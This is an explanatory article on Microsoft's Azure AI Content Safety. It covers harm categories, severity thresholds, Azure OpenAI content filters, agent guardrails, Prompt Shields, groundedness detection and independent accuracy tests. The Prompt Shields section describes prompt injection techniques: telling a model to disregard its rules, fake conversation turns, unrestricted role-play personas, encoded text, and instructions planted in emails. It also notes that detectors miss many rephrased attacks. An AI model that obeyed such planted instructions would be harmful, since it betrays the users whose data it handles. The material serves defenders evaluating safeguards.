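# Microsoft's Transparency Note for Azure AI Content Safety

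## How Azure AI Content Safety rates harmful content

Azure AI Content Safety is a Microsoft cloud service that rates text and images for four categories of harm, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Businesses use it to moderate what people post on their platforms and to check the inputs and outputs of AI models. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* (the Note) explains how the service works, which uses Microsoft intends for it and where it can fail. Microsoft has extended and partly renamed the service since the Note's text of 14 November 2024, and its documentation from 2025 and 2026 gives newer settings.

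### Origin and names

The technology began as a component of Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft released it as a separate service in public preview in May 2023 and made it generally available that October, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. Customers could then also use it on open-source models, other companies' models and anything their own users wrote, according to the launch article, Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for foundational technologies at Microsoft, said in the same article that the technology had been essential to releasing chat features in Bing, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. One early outside customer was South Australia's Department for Education, which used the service as the safety layer of a chatbot called EdChat,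 in a pilot with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools. The department's director of digital architecture praised the service, though the department was still evaluating the pilot.

Microsoft's older moderation product, Azure Content Moderator, gave only a yes-or-no answer for each type of content, such as profanity or adult material, and its AI classifiers handled only English. The newer service grades severity and works in several languages, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. It has no built-in list of forbidden terms, but customers can add their own. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and plans to retire it on 15 March 2027.

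Microsoft now groups its tools for building AI applications and agents under the name Microsoft Foundry, and by November 2026 it had given the service's product page the heading "Foundry Safety". Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a post of 18 November 2026, uses that name for the classifiers and also for controls on AI agents and tools for attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The product page still uses "Content Safety" for the detection of harmful content.

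Foundry customers will more often see the term "guardrails", which is easy to confuse with Content Safety. Jonathan (2026) asked on Microsoft's question forum whether the two were the same thing. A Microsoft moderator replied that Content Safety detects harmful content, while guardrails automatically apply the customer's policy to a model's traffic. Customers who call Content Safety directly have to write the code that applies their policy.

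### Four categories, four levels

In the Note, Microsoft defines hate as attacks on a person or identity group, or pejorative or discriminatory language about them, based on attributes such as race, nationality, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion, immigration status, ability or body size. The sexual category covers language about anatomy, romantic relationships, erotic or affectionate acts, prostitution, pornography and sexual assault. The violence category covers language about physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage or kill someone or something, as well as descriptions of weapons. The self-harm category covers language about physical actions intended to injure or kill oneself.

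These definitions are broad, and three of them mostly describe a subject. A sentence about a happy marriage falls within the sexual category, and a page of first-aid advice can fall within self-harm. The severity level separates harmless content from harmful content. Microsoft describes it as a measure of how serious it would be to display the content, so a 6 means that the content would be very harmful if shown, not that the classification is very likely to be correct.

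| Level | Name | Description in the Note (2024) | Ratings on the full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Terms from the four categories in general, journalistic, scientific, medical or similar professional contexts | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | Low | Prejudiced or opinionated views, offensive language, stereotyping, fictional worlds such as games and novels, depictions at low intensity | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Medium | Insulting, mocking or intimidating language towards identity groups; seeking or carrying out harmful instructions; glorifying or promoting harm at medium intensity | 4 and 5 |
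| 6 | High | Explicit and severe harmful instructions or abuse; endorsement of severe harm; extreme or illegal harm; radicalization | 6 and 7 |

The last column shows why the numbers skip. According to the service documentation that Microsoft updated on 21 November 2025, the text classifier rates text from 0 to 7. If a customer asks for the shorter scale, the service rounds each odd rating down to an even number. The image classifier returns only the four even values.

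Rounding to the short scale loses some useful distinctions. For violence, level 4 covers threats and fantasies about harming someone, while level 5 covers direct instructions for harming specific people or groups. The short scale reports both as 4, so only customers who use the full scale can treat them differently.

Microsoft also defines the severity levels at greater length for each category, and these definitions include content that the one-word names might not suggest. In the June 2026 version, low-severity hate includes positive or protective statements about identity groups, and Microsoft's examples of low-severity images include imagery from a "No Hate Speech" movement. A customer who blocks everything from low upwards may therefore block campaigns against hate. Medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide and mentions of known mass shootings, even where the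 writer endorses neither, yet the safe level covers educational and historical contexts. The definitions do not make clear whether a school essay on the Holocaust would be rated safe or medium.

Self-harm has a similar boundary between low and medium severity. Microsoft's example of low severity is a person who describes distress and thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Expressing a wish for suicide counts as medium. Microsoft's default filter starts blocking at medium severity.

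### Text, images and custom categories

Customers use the classifiers through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another. In the 2024 Note, Microsoft lists an API for text, one for images and a multimodal one for the two together. The text and image APIs cover all four categories. Customers can also try the classifiers without writing code on a website called Content Safety Studio.

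The multimodal interface rates an image and its text together because the two can be harmless separately but cruel in combination. One example in Microsoft's documentation combines an ordinary photograph of a man with Parkinson's disease and a joke about someone who "friended and unfriended" the writer 45 times in 15 seconds. The interface can use text supplied with the image or extract it from the image by optical character recognition.

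For multimodal detection, the Note of November 2024 listed only hate, whereas Microsoft's *Multimodal API Private Preview Documentation*, online in the same month, listed all four categories. The service documentation of November 2025 also defines multimodal severity levels for all four. A customer who relied on the 2024 Note alone would now underestimate what the multimodal interface covers.

In 2024, Microsoft released custom categories in preview for businesses that need to catch content outside the four built-in categories. The "rapid" version, from May, lets a customer describe a newly emerging pattern of harmful content and scan text and images for matches. The "standard" version, from July, trains a text classifier on the customer's own definition and examples. In the Note, Microsoft recommends supplying examples of both content that belongs in the category and content that does not,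 and says that custom categories should complement the built-in four, not replace them. As of November 2026, Microsoft still warned on the product page that custom categories work well only in English.

### From input to action

In a direct call to the service, the customer's application sends it text, an image or both. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort content into classes, gives the content a severity level in each harm category. The same content can score in several categories. The service returns the ratings, and the application compares each one with the threshold the customer has set for that category. If any rating reaches its threshold, the application takes the action the customer has chosen, such as blocking the content or holding it for a human moderator.

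The application acts when the rating in at least one category is at or above the customer's threshold for that category.

In a hypothetical example, a commenter on a sports site insults a rival club's supporters and threatens to beat them up. The service rates the comment 2 for hate, 4 for violence, and 0 for sexual content and self-harm. If the site has set every threshold at 4, it blocks the comment for its violence rating alone. If every threshold is 6, the site publishes the comment, because this rule compares each rating with its own threshold and doesn't add the ratings together. A site that wanted to be stricter about hate than about violence could set the hate threshold at 2 and the violence threshold at 6, and it would then block the same comment for its hate rating alone.

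A false positive occurs when the system flags harmless content as harmful. Microsoft's Transparency Note gives the example of "you are a good person" receiving a hate rating of 4. A false negative occurs when the system passes harmful content as harmless, as when "you are an idiot" receives a 0. In the Note's example of a correct detection, the same sentence receives a 2 and the system rejects it.

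The threshold in the last example is implicitly 2. With a threshold of 4, the same insult would receive the same correct rating but still appear on the site. Harmful content can therefore get through because the classifier misjudged it or because the customer chose to tolerate that level of harm, and better classifiers fix only the first problem. Lowering the threshold can only add to what a site blocks, which means fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

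Customers can explore this trade-off in Content Safety Studio by setting the "match severity level", the lowest rating that counts as a match. At 6, only content rated 6 matches, while at 0 all content does, even content rated safe if the definition is taken literally. In Microsoft's example, the operator of a children's game might set the level below the default so that milder material matches, while the operator of a game for adults might set it above the default. Microsoft suggests that customers test the setting on their own data and adjust it until the balance of errors suits them.

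The Note's wording is confusing because it uses "accept" in two senses. When it explains the match severity level, Microsoft writes that the system will "accept" an input that counts as a match for harm, but in the examples of errors, "accepts" means that the system lets the content through. Microsoft also describes a level of 6 as "100%", which could lead readers to mistake severity for certainty. Only the Studio has the match severity control, so customers who call the API have to build an equivalent comparison into their applications.

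### The same ratings inside Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI customers get these classifiers without calling Content Safety themselves. A content filter runs alongside the language model and checks both the prompt and the model's answer, or completion. In Foundry, this filter is now part of the guardrails. It uses the same four harm categories and calls the levels safe, low, medium and high. There are also detectors for other problems, including prompts that try to subvert the model and answers that their sources don't support.

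In a chat, the harm classifiers examine the most recent user message, according to Microsoft's configuration guide of May 2026. If a prompt reaches the threshold, the request returns an error instead of an answer. If the prompt passes but the model's answer reaches the threshold, the application normally receives no text, only a marker that the answer was filtered. But if the application displays the answer as the model writes it, the filter stops the stream when it detects harmful content, and by then the user may have read the beginning.

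Requests also go through unfiltered when the filter is unavailable or cannot finish in time, according to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response still has the ordinary success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter's results. An application that does not check for that message will treat the response as if it had been filtered.

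In the default policies that Microsoft had published by June 2026, the threshold is medium in all four categories, for both prompts and completions. The filter therefore blocks content rated medium or high and allows content rated low. Content rated safe gets a label in the results, but customers cannot set the filter to block it. The default filter would block the invented comment above, which has a violence rating of 4, but allow "You are an idiot", which has a rating of 2.

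The default for models that generate images is uncertain. The June 2026 policies list it as medium, but a page that Microsoft maintained in May 2026 for the older "classic" Foundry portal lists it as low, which is stricter. Customers who depend on the difference would benefit from testing the filter. Microsoft suggests sending a prompt that should trigger it and checking whether it does.

Any customer can change the thresholds, separately for each category and for prompts and completions. A December 2025 version of Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists three settings open to everyone: block low and above, block medium and above, or block only high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to use "annotate only", which returns the ratings without blocking anything. At that time, only "managed customers" could apply for it, and Microsoft was not admitting new ones.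 According to the 2026 documentation, approval is still required, and customers cannot edit Microsoft's default guardrail, so anyone who wants different thresholds has to create a new guardrail and assign it to the model.

Foundry also applies guardrails to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as search engines or databases. An agent's guardrail can also check what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, although both checks were still in preview in June 2026. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model. If a customer assigns the agent a separate guardrail, it completely replaces the model's. In an example from Microsoft's guardrails overview, a model has a high violence threshold, while its agent has a low threshold for user messages and final answers and no violence control on tools. The agent's low threshold, which is stricter,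 applies to the conversation, but what the agent sends to tools and what they return are not checked for violence.

The same overview mislabels the filter's thresholds, calling low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive", and the June 2026 page on harm categories repeats the error. According to the descriptions beside the labels, a low threshold flags everything from low severity upwards, while a high threshold flags only the worst content. Microsoft's December 2025 guide correctly calls blocking from low upwards the strictest configuration. The 2024 Note is consistent with that guide, warning that levels set too low will flag harmless content and levels set too high will let harmful content spread. A school that trusted the labels and chose high for safety would get the loosest filter available without Microsoft's approval.

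## Prompt Shields and groundedness detection

Neither Prompt Shields nor groundedness detection appears in the Note's text of 14 November 2024, although both were already part of the service. Prompt Shields looks for attempts to override a language model's instructions. Groundedness detection checks a model's answer against source material that the customer supplies. Microsoft had released public previews of both in March 2024, and its catalog entry *Azure AI Content Safety*, last updated in September 2024, lists them among the service's core features. It is unconfirmed whether any later version of the Note covers them.

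The 2024 text explains how the harm classifiers can fail, but not how Prompt Shields and groundedness detection can. Microsoft gives their limits in the documentation for each feature. Some of that documentation dates from May 2026, but some of the figures below come from 2024 and may have changed.

### Attacks in prompts and in documents

Developers usually give a language model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions (for example, to discuss only the company's products). The model receives these instructions, the user's message and any documents as text, and it can follow an attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In a June 2025 blog post, Microsoft cited the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which considers prompt injection the top threat to language models.

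The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* classifies attacks by where they enter. In a user prompt attack, the user tries to get the model to break its rules. In a document attack, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the user may be the victim. For example, an employee might ask an AI assistant to summarize the morning's emails, one of which tells the assistant to send private messages to a stranger. A detector that examined only the employee's innocent request would miss the attack.

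Microsoft lists four classes of user prompt attack:

- attempts to change the system's rules, for instance by telling the model to disregard them
- invented conversation turns, which the user places inside a single message to confuse the model
- role-play, in which the user gives the model a persona without the usual limits, or attributes emotions and opinions to it
- encoding, in which the user relies on ciphers or transformed text to get around the rules

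The same four classes apply to documents, along with six others that describe the attacker's goal: manipulating information, gaining access to the system's infrastructure, stealing or deleting data, making the model unusable, committing fraud, and spreading malware.

Some harmless requests resemble these descriptions. A programmer may have a good reason to ask for encoded output, and a drama teacher may want a chatbot to play a character with strong opinions. Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may flag legitimate prompts and miss attacks, and tells customers to always add other layers of validation. The warning is easy to overlook because it comes in a troubleshooting list, after advice on invalid keys and exceeded rate limits.

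Microsoft is less clear about whether Prompt Shields should catch plain requests for harmful content. None of the four classes covers a user who asks for hate speech without trying to override any rules. Yet in one of Microsoft's usage scenarios, a content-writing platform uses Prompt Shields to block such requests. The harm classifiers are the more obvious tool for this, and customers who rely on Prompt Shields alone could miss some of them.

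### What Prompt Shields receives and returns

In a direct call, the application submits the user's prompt and a list of documents, all as text. According to Microsoft's quickstart guide as of May 2026, the service returns one true-or-false value for the prompt and one for each document. True means the service detected an attack, and in that case Microsoft recommends "review and action". The application has to take that action itself, as with the harm ratings.

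The response does not include the class of attack or a severity level. An application therefore cannot treat suspected fraud more strictly than suspected role-play, and its developer has no threshold to adjust if the detector produces too many false positives.

Microsoft's March 2024 release notes describe Prompt Shields as analyzing attacks embedded in "documents or images". The interface in the 2026 quickstart accepts only text, so an application would have to extract any words from an image before submitting them.

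Microsoft trained and tested the detector on Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It may work less well in other languages. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* advised customers to do their own testing in all cases, but the language section of the May 2026 version omits this advice.

Microsoft's May 2024 preview documentation, also titled *Prompt Shields*, limits the prompt to 10,000 characters and documents to 10,000. Longer inputs cause an error. Under those limits, an application that reads long reports would have to split them and check each piece. The 2026 page refers readers elsewhere for the current limits.

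### How many attacks it catches

The most useful independent figures come from IBM researchers, but they concern an older version of Prompt Shields. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defenses, including the October 2023 preview of the jailbreak detector that Microsoft later developed into Prompt Shields. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The combined test set had 2,220 malicious prompts and 19,870 harmless ones.

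Microsoft's detector caught 26.4% of the malicious prompts. Of the prompts it flagged, 94.1% were malicious (its precision). That works out to about 37 false alarms, or 0.2% of the harmless prompts. The table compares it with three other detectors from the same test, with false-positive rates calculated the same way.

| Detector | Malicious prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
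| Microsoft's jailbreak detector (October 2023 preview) | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Protect AI (v2) | 27.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 69.3% | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92.1% | 3.6% |

The comparison is partly unfair to Microsoft's detector, which looks poor at catching malicious prompts. Many of the "malicious" prompts are plain harmful requests that don't try to override a model's rules. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian also check for harmful content. Microsoft's detector and Protect AI's model check for attacks on the model, and their detection rates are almost the same. Granite Guardian is also IBM's own product.

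The detection rate varied widely within the test set. Microsoft's detector caught 58.5% of the 376 malicious prompts in one portion, which includes two collections of published jailbreaks. The paper gives the same figures for the other 1,844 malicious prompts, but this seems to be a mistake, because the combined results imply that the detector caught only about 20% of them. Even a 58.5% detection rate would miss many attacks, and attackers can also reword their prompts to evade detection.

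A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. About one in ten prompts in the IBM test was malicious. If one in a thousand were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, 100,000 prompts would produce about 26 correct alarms and 185 false ones.

The IBM test did not measure document attacks, and results on ordinary prompts may not predict how well a detector handles them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines how often detectors flag harmless text that AI agents receive from their tools. Protect AI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. In the first benchmark, those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the agents' tasks. Other detectors flagged almost nothing. These figures don't show how Prompt Shields would perform, but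 they are a good reason to test it on tool outputs before using it to protect an agent.

Three Microsoft researchers warn more broadly in *CorrectGuard* that a benchmark may poorly predict how a guardrail performs in production (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026). They tested three openly available guardrails, none of them Microsoft's, on 13 public datasets. On average across the datasets, a small version of Granite Guardian 3.1 missed 59% of the inputs it should have flagged, compared with 8% for the larger Granite Guardian 3.0 in the IBM test. The models differ in size as well as version, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap.

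Checking a guardrail in production is difficult too, because privacy rules can prevent people from reading what users write. The operator then sees each decision but cannot tell whether it was right. Faulkner and colleagues trained or prompted other models to predict whether each decision was correct. The best predictions were about 25 percentage points more accurate than trusting the guardrail, but the gains varied sharply between guardrails and datasets.

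### Checking an answer against its sources

Groundedness detection detects a different failure, in which a model gives an answer its sources don't support. It is meant for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. A hospital might use this method to summarize patient records, or a shop to answer questions about its products.

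Microsoft's *Quickstart*, in its version of 13 November 2024, a day before the Note's text, describes the exchange in detail. The application submits the model's answer and the source material. If the answer responds to a question, the application can include that as well. It can also specify whether the task is answering a question or summarizing, and whether the subject is medical or general. The service returns:

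- a true-or-false judgment on whether the answer contains unsupported material
- the proportion of the text that is unsupported, from 0 to 1
- the unsupported passages themselves

The proportion measures how much of the text lacks support, which may have little to do with how serious an error is. One wrong dose in a long medical summary could result in a low proportion.

In a March 2024 blog post, Microsoft said it had trained a language model specifically for this comparison. The model classifies the source as supporting a claim, refuting it or being neutral. Some developers had previously used a general language model to check whether an answer was grounded, but Microsoft thought this missed too many unsupported claims.

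The service can flag a claim even when it judges that the source does not contradict it. In Microsoft's sample, the source says a bank worker earns 10 an hour, but the answer gives 12. The service flags the answer, but its explanation labels the relationship between the answer and the source "neutral" because the source never mentions 12. Most readers would say that the source contradicts the answer, so the explanation is less reliable than the flag in this case.

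Customers can get such explanations by turning on "reasoning", or have the service rewrite unsupported passages by turning on "correction". In November 2024, both options required customers to connect a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from their own Azure OpenAI account, and both added processing time and fees. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* still includes both options. It recommends the faster mode without reasoning for live applications, and reasoning for development and debugging.

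The 2026 page marks only correction as a preview, which suggests that groundedness detection itself has left that stage. The Chinese version of the quickstart, Microsoft's *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, still called the whole feature a preview in May 2026, but it is probably out of date because it specifies GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than the one in the 2024 English text.

Groundedness detection officially supports only English. The service accepts other languages without returning an error, so a customer could use it on German answers without noticing that Microsoft had not optimized it for German. The 2024 quickstart limits the answer and the question to 7,500 characters each. Microsoft's documentation as of May 2024 limits source material to 55,000 characters per request.

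### When a grounded answer is false

Suppose a library's annual report states that visitors borrowed 12,400 books in March. A user asks the library's chatbot for the number, and it answers with a sentence giving the figure as 14,200. The application sends the question, the answer and the report to the service. If the detector works correctly, it returns true to indicate unsupported material and identifies the sentence with the wrong figure. With correction turned on, the service should change 14,200 to 12,400.

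If whoever typed the report swapped two digits and the real number was 14,200, the chatbot's answer would be true but ungrounded, and the service would replace it with a false one. An answer of 12,400 would pass the check because the service compares answers only with the report, not with the library's actual loans.

Microsoft tells customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date, particularly in fields such as healthcare. The Decoder reported that when Microsoft introduced its correction tool, it stressed that the tool improves consistency with the sources but does not guarantee accuracy. Microsoft's documentation is sometimes less precise, describing ungrounded answers as "non-factual".

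Correction can fix a number but drop its date, as one of Microsoft's examples shows. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The model answers 5%, and the service corrects this to "The interest rate is 4.5%." A user who reads this in 2026 could take an old rate for the current one.

### No sound measurement of groundedness detection

The only published test of groundedness detection appears to be *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, an undated article by Shelf, a company that sells knowledge-management software. Shelf took 1,000 questions and answers from AdversarialQA, a public dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer, and shuffled the answers to 250 of the questions. The service flagged 88 of the shuffled answers (35.2%) and wrongly flagged 33 of the 750 unshuffled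 ones (4.4%).

These numbers are discouraging, but the test is too weak to establish how well the service works. Shuffled answers do not resemble the mistakes language models usually make, such as a changed figure or an invented detail in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Shelf does not report whether it checked that every shuffled answer was wrong, or which settings it used. The settings could matter because the service treats the text as a summary unless the customer specifies a question-and-answer task.

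Shelf also compared the service's overall score on the shuffled questions with other methods' scores on RAGTruth, a dataset designed for testing this kind of detector. The service scored much lower, but the comparison would have been much more informative if Shelf had also run the service on RAGTruth.

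## Intended uses, limitations and the testing left to customers

Microsoft's November 2024 Note lists five intended uses for Azure AI Content Safety: social media, e-commerce, gaming, news and video sharing. The four harm categories cover much of what these businesses moderate, but not fake reviews or misinformation, both of which Microsoft names as problems. Microsoft gives no accuracy figures in the Note and asks customers to measure the service's errors on their own content. Independent researchers have published figures, but these differ widely between languages and datasets.

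### Intended uses and the four categories

| Setting | Problems Microsoft names | Fit with the harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Hate speech, cyberbullying, pornography | Good, though only partial for bullying |
| E-commerce | Fake reviews, offensive language | Offensive language only |
| Gaming | Misconduct, inappropriate behavior in chats and forums | Good for threats and abuse, none for cheating |
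| News | Uncivil comments, misinformation, hate speech | Good for hate speech, partial for incivility, none for misinformation |
| Video sharing | Violence, hate speech, pornography | Good, but the service does not accept video |

Classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm would not catch fake reviews. If a seller paid for a hundred reviews saying that a kettle boils fast and looks lovely, a perfectly accurate classifier would rate them all 0. Changing the threshold would not help, because the fraud lies in who wrote the reviews and why. Misinformation is similarly hard to catch, since a comment that gives the wrong closing time for polling stations can be polite. A news site could describe a particular rumor as a custom category and catch repetitions of it, but someone would first have to establish that the rumor was false.

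Bullying is a closer fit for the service. The Note's definition of hate focuses on identity groups, but its example of hate, "you are an idiot", mentions no group. A March 2025 version of Microsoft's *Harm categories* lists harassment and bullying under "hate and fairness". The service should therefore catch openly abusive messages. It is less suited to a campaign where twenty classmates each send one mildly unkind message, because it rates each message separately.

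The Note lists video moderation as an intended use but states that the system supports only text and image inputs. A video platform would have to extract still frames, transcribe the speech and submit both. Taking one frame every ten seconds could miss a two-second scene, and a still may not show harm that depends on movement.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) illustrates what can happen when customers expect the service to enforce rules outside its categories. It tested several detectors on 27 sets of requests that break rules based on the EU's AI Act. It scored them from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of harmful items a detector catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are right (precision). Microsoft's service scored 0 on 23 of the sets and at most 3.8 on the other four, while Amazon's equivalent scored as high as 65. These results reflect the service's scope and don't measure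 its error rate for hate or violence.

### How the stated limitations cause errors

Microsoft's broadest warning is that the service relies on machine learning, which can have biases and errors. A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled. If most of the examples containing the word "gay" are abusive, the classifier may learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. It could then flag a parent's announcement of their gay child's wedding and miss a cruel remark that doesn't use the word.

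The Note lists the same eight supported languages as the Prompt Shields documentation: Chinese, Japanese and six European languages, including English. Microsoft warns that the service might not detect inappropriate content in other languages. A customer cannot tell from a rating of 0 whether a Burmese comment is harmless or the classifier could not interpret it.

Image detection may fail if a picture is unclear or edited. The cause may be innocent, as with a dark photograph, or a user may have blurred or cropped the image to evade detection. Text detection may miss new slang, since people can give an ordinary word an abusive meaning within days, before Microsoft updates the classifier. Customers can use custom categories in the meantime, though Microsoft warns that these may need repeated adjustment.

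Missing context is harder to fix. "I know where you live" may be a threat or an offer of a lift, depending on who wrote it and what came before. The Note's advice on length can make this worse. It gives a limit of 1,000 characters per call and says shorter texts produce more accurate results, but a customer who splits a long post may separate a quoted slur from the sentence condemning it.

Microsoft warns that the service might have trouble handling large volumes of content and might not identify urgent content quickly enough to alert moderators. During a delay, readers see harmful comments on sites that publish before checking, while sites that check first have to hold all comments back. Microsoft also slows requests from free-tier customers once they reach the tier's transaction limit. The Note does not give response times, so customers who moderate live chat have to measure them.

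### Measuring the errors

Microsoft says it gives no accuracy figures because the service has many uses and its performance depends on the customer's use and data. It concludes that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". Its FAQ describes the service as "more accurate" than the older Content Moderator, but gives no figures either.

The Note says customers should evaluate the service before a large rollout. They collect content from the setting where they will use it, have people label that content, and compare the labels with the service's ratings to calculate false-positive and false-negative rates. Customers then choose a threshold, check whether errors are more common for some groups, places or categories, and repeat the process. Content Safety Studio has ready-made test data, but it cannot show how well the service will work for a customer's own users.

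Microsoft suggests that customers start with 50 rows of text or 50 images for each category. That is enough to find gross failures, but not to estimate an error rate precisely.

In a hypothetical test, the service gets 5 of 50 items wrong, an error rate of 10%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 4% to 21% at the 95% confidence level. For an observed rate p, a sample of n items and z = 1.96, its formula is:

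(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 50 errors in 500 items, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the interval would narrow to about 8% to 13%. Comparisons between groups need even more data. If the 50 items were split equally among five groups, each group would have ten, and a group with no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 28%.

As with prompt attacks, most flags can be false alarms when harmful content is rare. In a second hypothetical, a site receives 100,000 comments, of which 1% are harmful, and its detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector would correctly flag 900 harmful comments and wrongly flag 4,950 harmless ones.

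| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless comments | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. On a test set in which half the comments were harmful, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. *SITO* (2026), a study of another company's safety service, warns of this base-rate problem. Customers therefore need to know how common harmful content is on their site, and they cannot measure this from a sample they have deliberately filled with harmful examples. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.5%, with the same recall, would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to about 65%.

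### Human review and feedback

Microsoft recommends that customers use the service to support human judgment rather than to automate moderation fully. Reviewers can correct mistakes and help people who believe the service wrongly flagged their content. In one passage, Microsoft goes further and says a human moderator should review the decision when the system flags something. At 30 seconds per flag, the 5,850 flags in the example would take about 49 hours. A busy site may have to review only some flags, such as appeals and borderline ratings, and accept more errors among the rest.

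Reviewing flagged comments also won't find the 100 harmful ones that the detector missed. These are scattered among 94,150 unflagged comments, so a random check of 1,000 would find about one. User reports are a more practical way to find them. Microsoft tells customers to invite feedback and give people a separate, clear way to report problems. It also wants moderators to be trained and to know when to overrule the system.

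Customers should also tell users how moderation works and why their content might be flagged or removed. The Note promises "clear and understandable explanations" from the service, but a harm rating is just a category and a number. A rating such as "Hate, 4" will not mean much to a user whose comment was removed, so the customer has to explain the rest.

Testing continues after launch, as language and users change. According to the July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*, customers can choose to send Microsoft examples of their content and the severity levels to help improve the service. The document also states that customers are responsible for how they use and implement the technology.

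### Independent tests of the current service

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested Azure AI Content Safety on English and on seven Southeast Asian languages, none of which is among the eight in the Note. They took 600 prompts from three English safety benchmarks and machine-translated them. Fluent speakers then corrected the translations and made them sound natural.

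| Language | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.5 | 7.2% | 43% |
| Indonesian | 46.0 | 5.2% | 31% |
| Tamil | 41.4 | 6.0% | 28% |
| Vietnamese | 36.7 | 6.4% | 24% |
| Thai | 36.1 | 5.6% | 23% |
| Malay | 35.4 | 7.2% | 23% |
| Tagalog | 26.7 | 3.2% | 16% |
| Burmese | 21.2 | 5.6% | 13% |

The estimates in the last column are calculated from the other two columns, assuming that half the prompts were harmful, which is roughly the balance that Tasawong and colleagues describe. The service caught far fewer harmful prompts in Burmese than in English, but its false-positive rate stayed low in every language. A customer who relied on complaints about wrongly blocked content might never notice that the service was missing harmful prompts in Burmese.

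The English result is also weak, probably in part because general safety benchmarks include requests that none of the four categories covers, such as requests for help with fraud. This does not explain the drop between languages, because the prompts were translations of one another.

Tasawong and colleagues also had native speakers write prompts about local subjects. On the English versions, the service flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts, but its F1 score was 44.0. It scored 88.5 out of 100 on a measure that covers every possible threshold. This suggests that the service usually rated harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the harmful prompts. Testing thresholds, as Microsoft advises, could make a large difference in such a case.

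The service did worst on requests for content that breaks local norms, including misinformation. Its F1 score was 21.3 in English and 7.9 in the local languages, and it caught none of the harmful requests in Thai. Other commercial services also did poorly on the benchmark. Microsoft's average score across all the prompt tests was 65.7 on the threshold-independent measure, compared with 64.6 for Google's Model Armor and 72.3 for OpenAI's moderation service.

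In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested the same Microsoft service on languages used in Singapore, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They built a competing classifier, so their comparisons between the two deserve some caution. The table gives the F1 scores of Microsoft's service on three public datasets.

| Dataset | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
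|---|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench | 66.0 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 48.7 |
| SGHateCheck | 76.8 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 75.3 |
| SGToxicGuard | 69.5 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 30.1 |

Scores for Tamil range from 30.1 to 75.3. Chinese is on Microsoft's list of supported languages and Malay is not, but the service does clearly better in Chinese than in Malay on only one of the three datasets. The list is therefore a poor guide to how well the service will work on a particular site. Results within a harm category can also vary widely. For the more serious level of self-harm content, the F1 score was 65.7 on RabakBench and 29.8 on BeaverTails, a general English dataset.

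Tan and colleagues also asked native speakers to write 391 difficult cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Microsoft's service classified 72.6% correctly, the best result of the six systems they compared. However, a system that flagged everything would have scored 79%, because 309 of the cases were unsafe. Customers who build their own test sets can be misled in the same way if they look only at accuracy.

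### The audit of the older Content Moderator

The largest audit of Microsoft's text moderation, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), covers the older Azure Content Moderator, so its error rates do not apply to Azure AI Content Safety. The audit sent five million queries in English to five commercial services between March and August 2024. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) is a preliminary version that covers the same Microsoft product and gives almost the same error rates on the datasets the two papers share, so it is not separate evidence.

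Content Moderator made opposite kinds of errors on different datasets. On ToxiGen, which contains hate speech without obvious slurs, it missed 63.9% of the hateful texts and flagged 16.4% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, which contains short and explicit posts, it missed 10.3% of the hateful texts and flagged 61.2% of the harmless ones.

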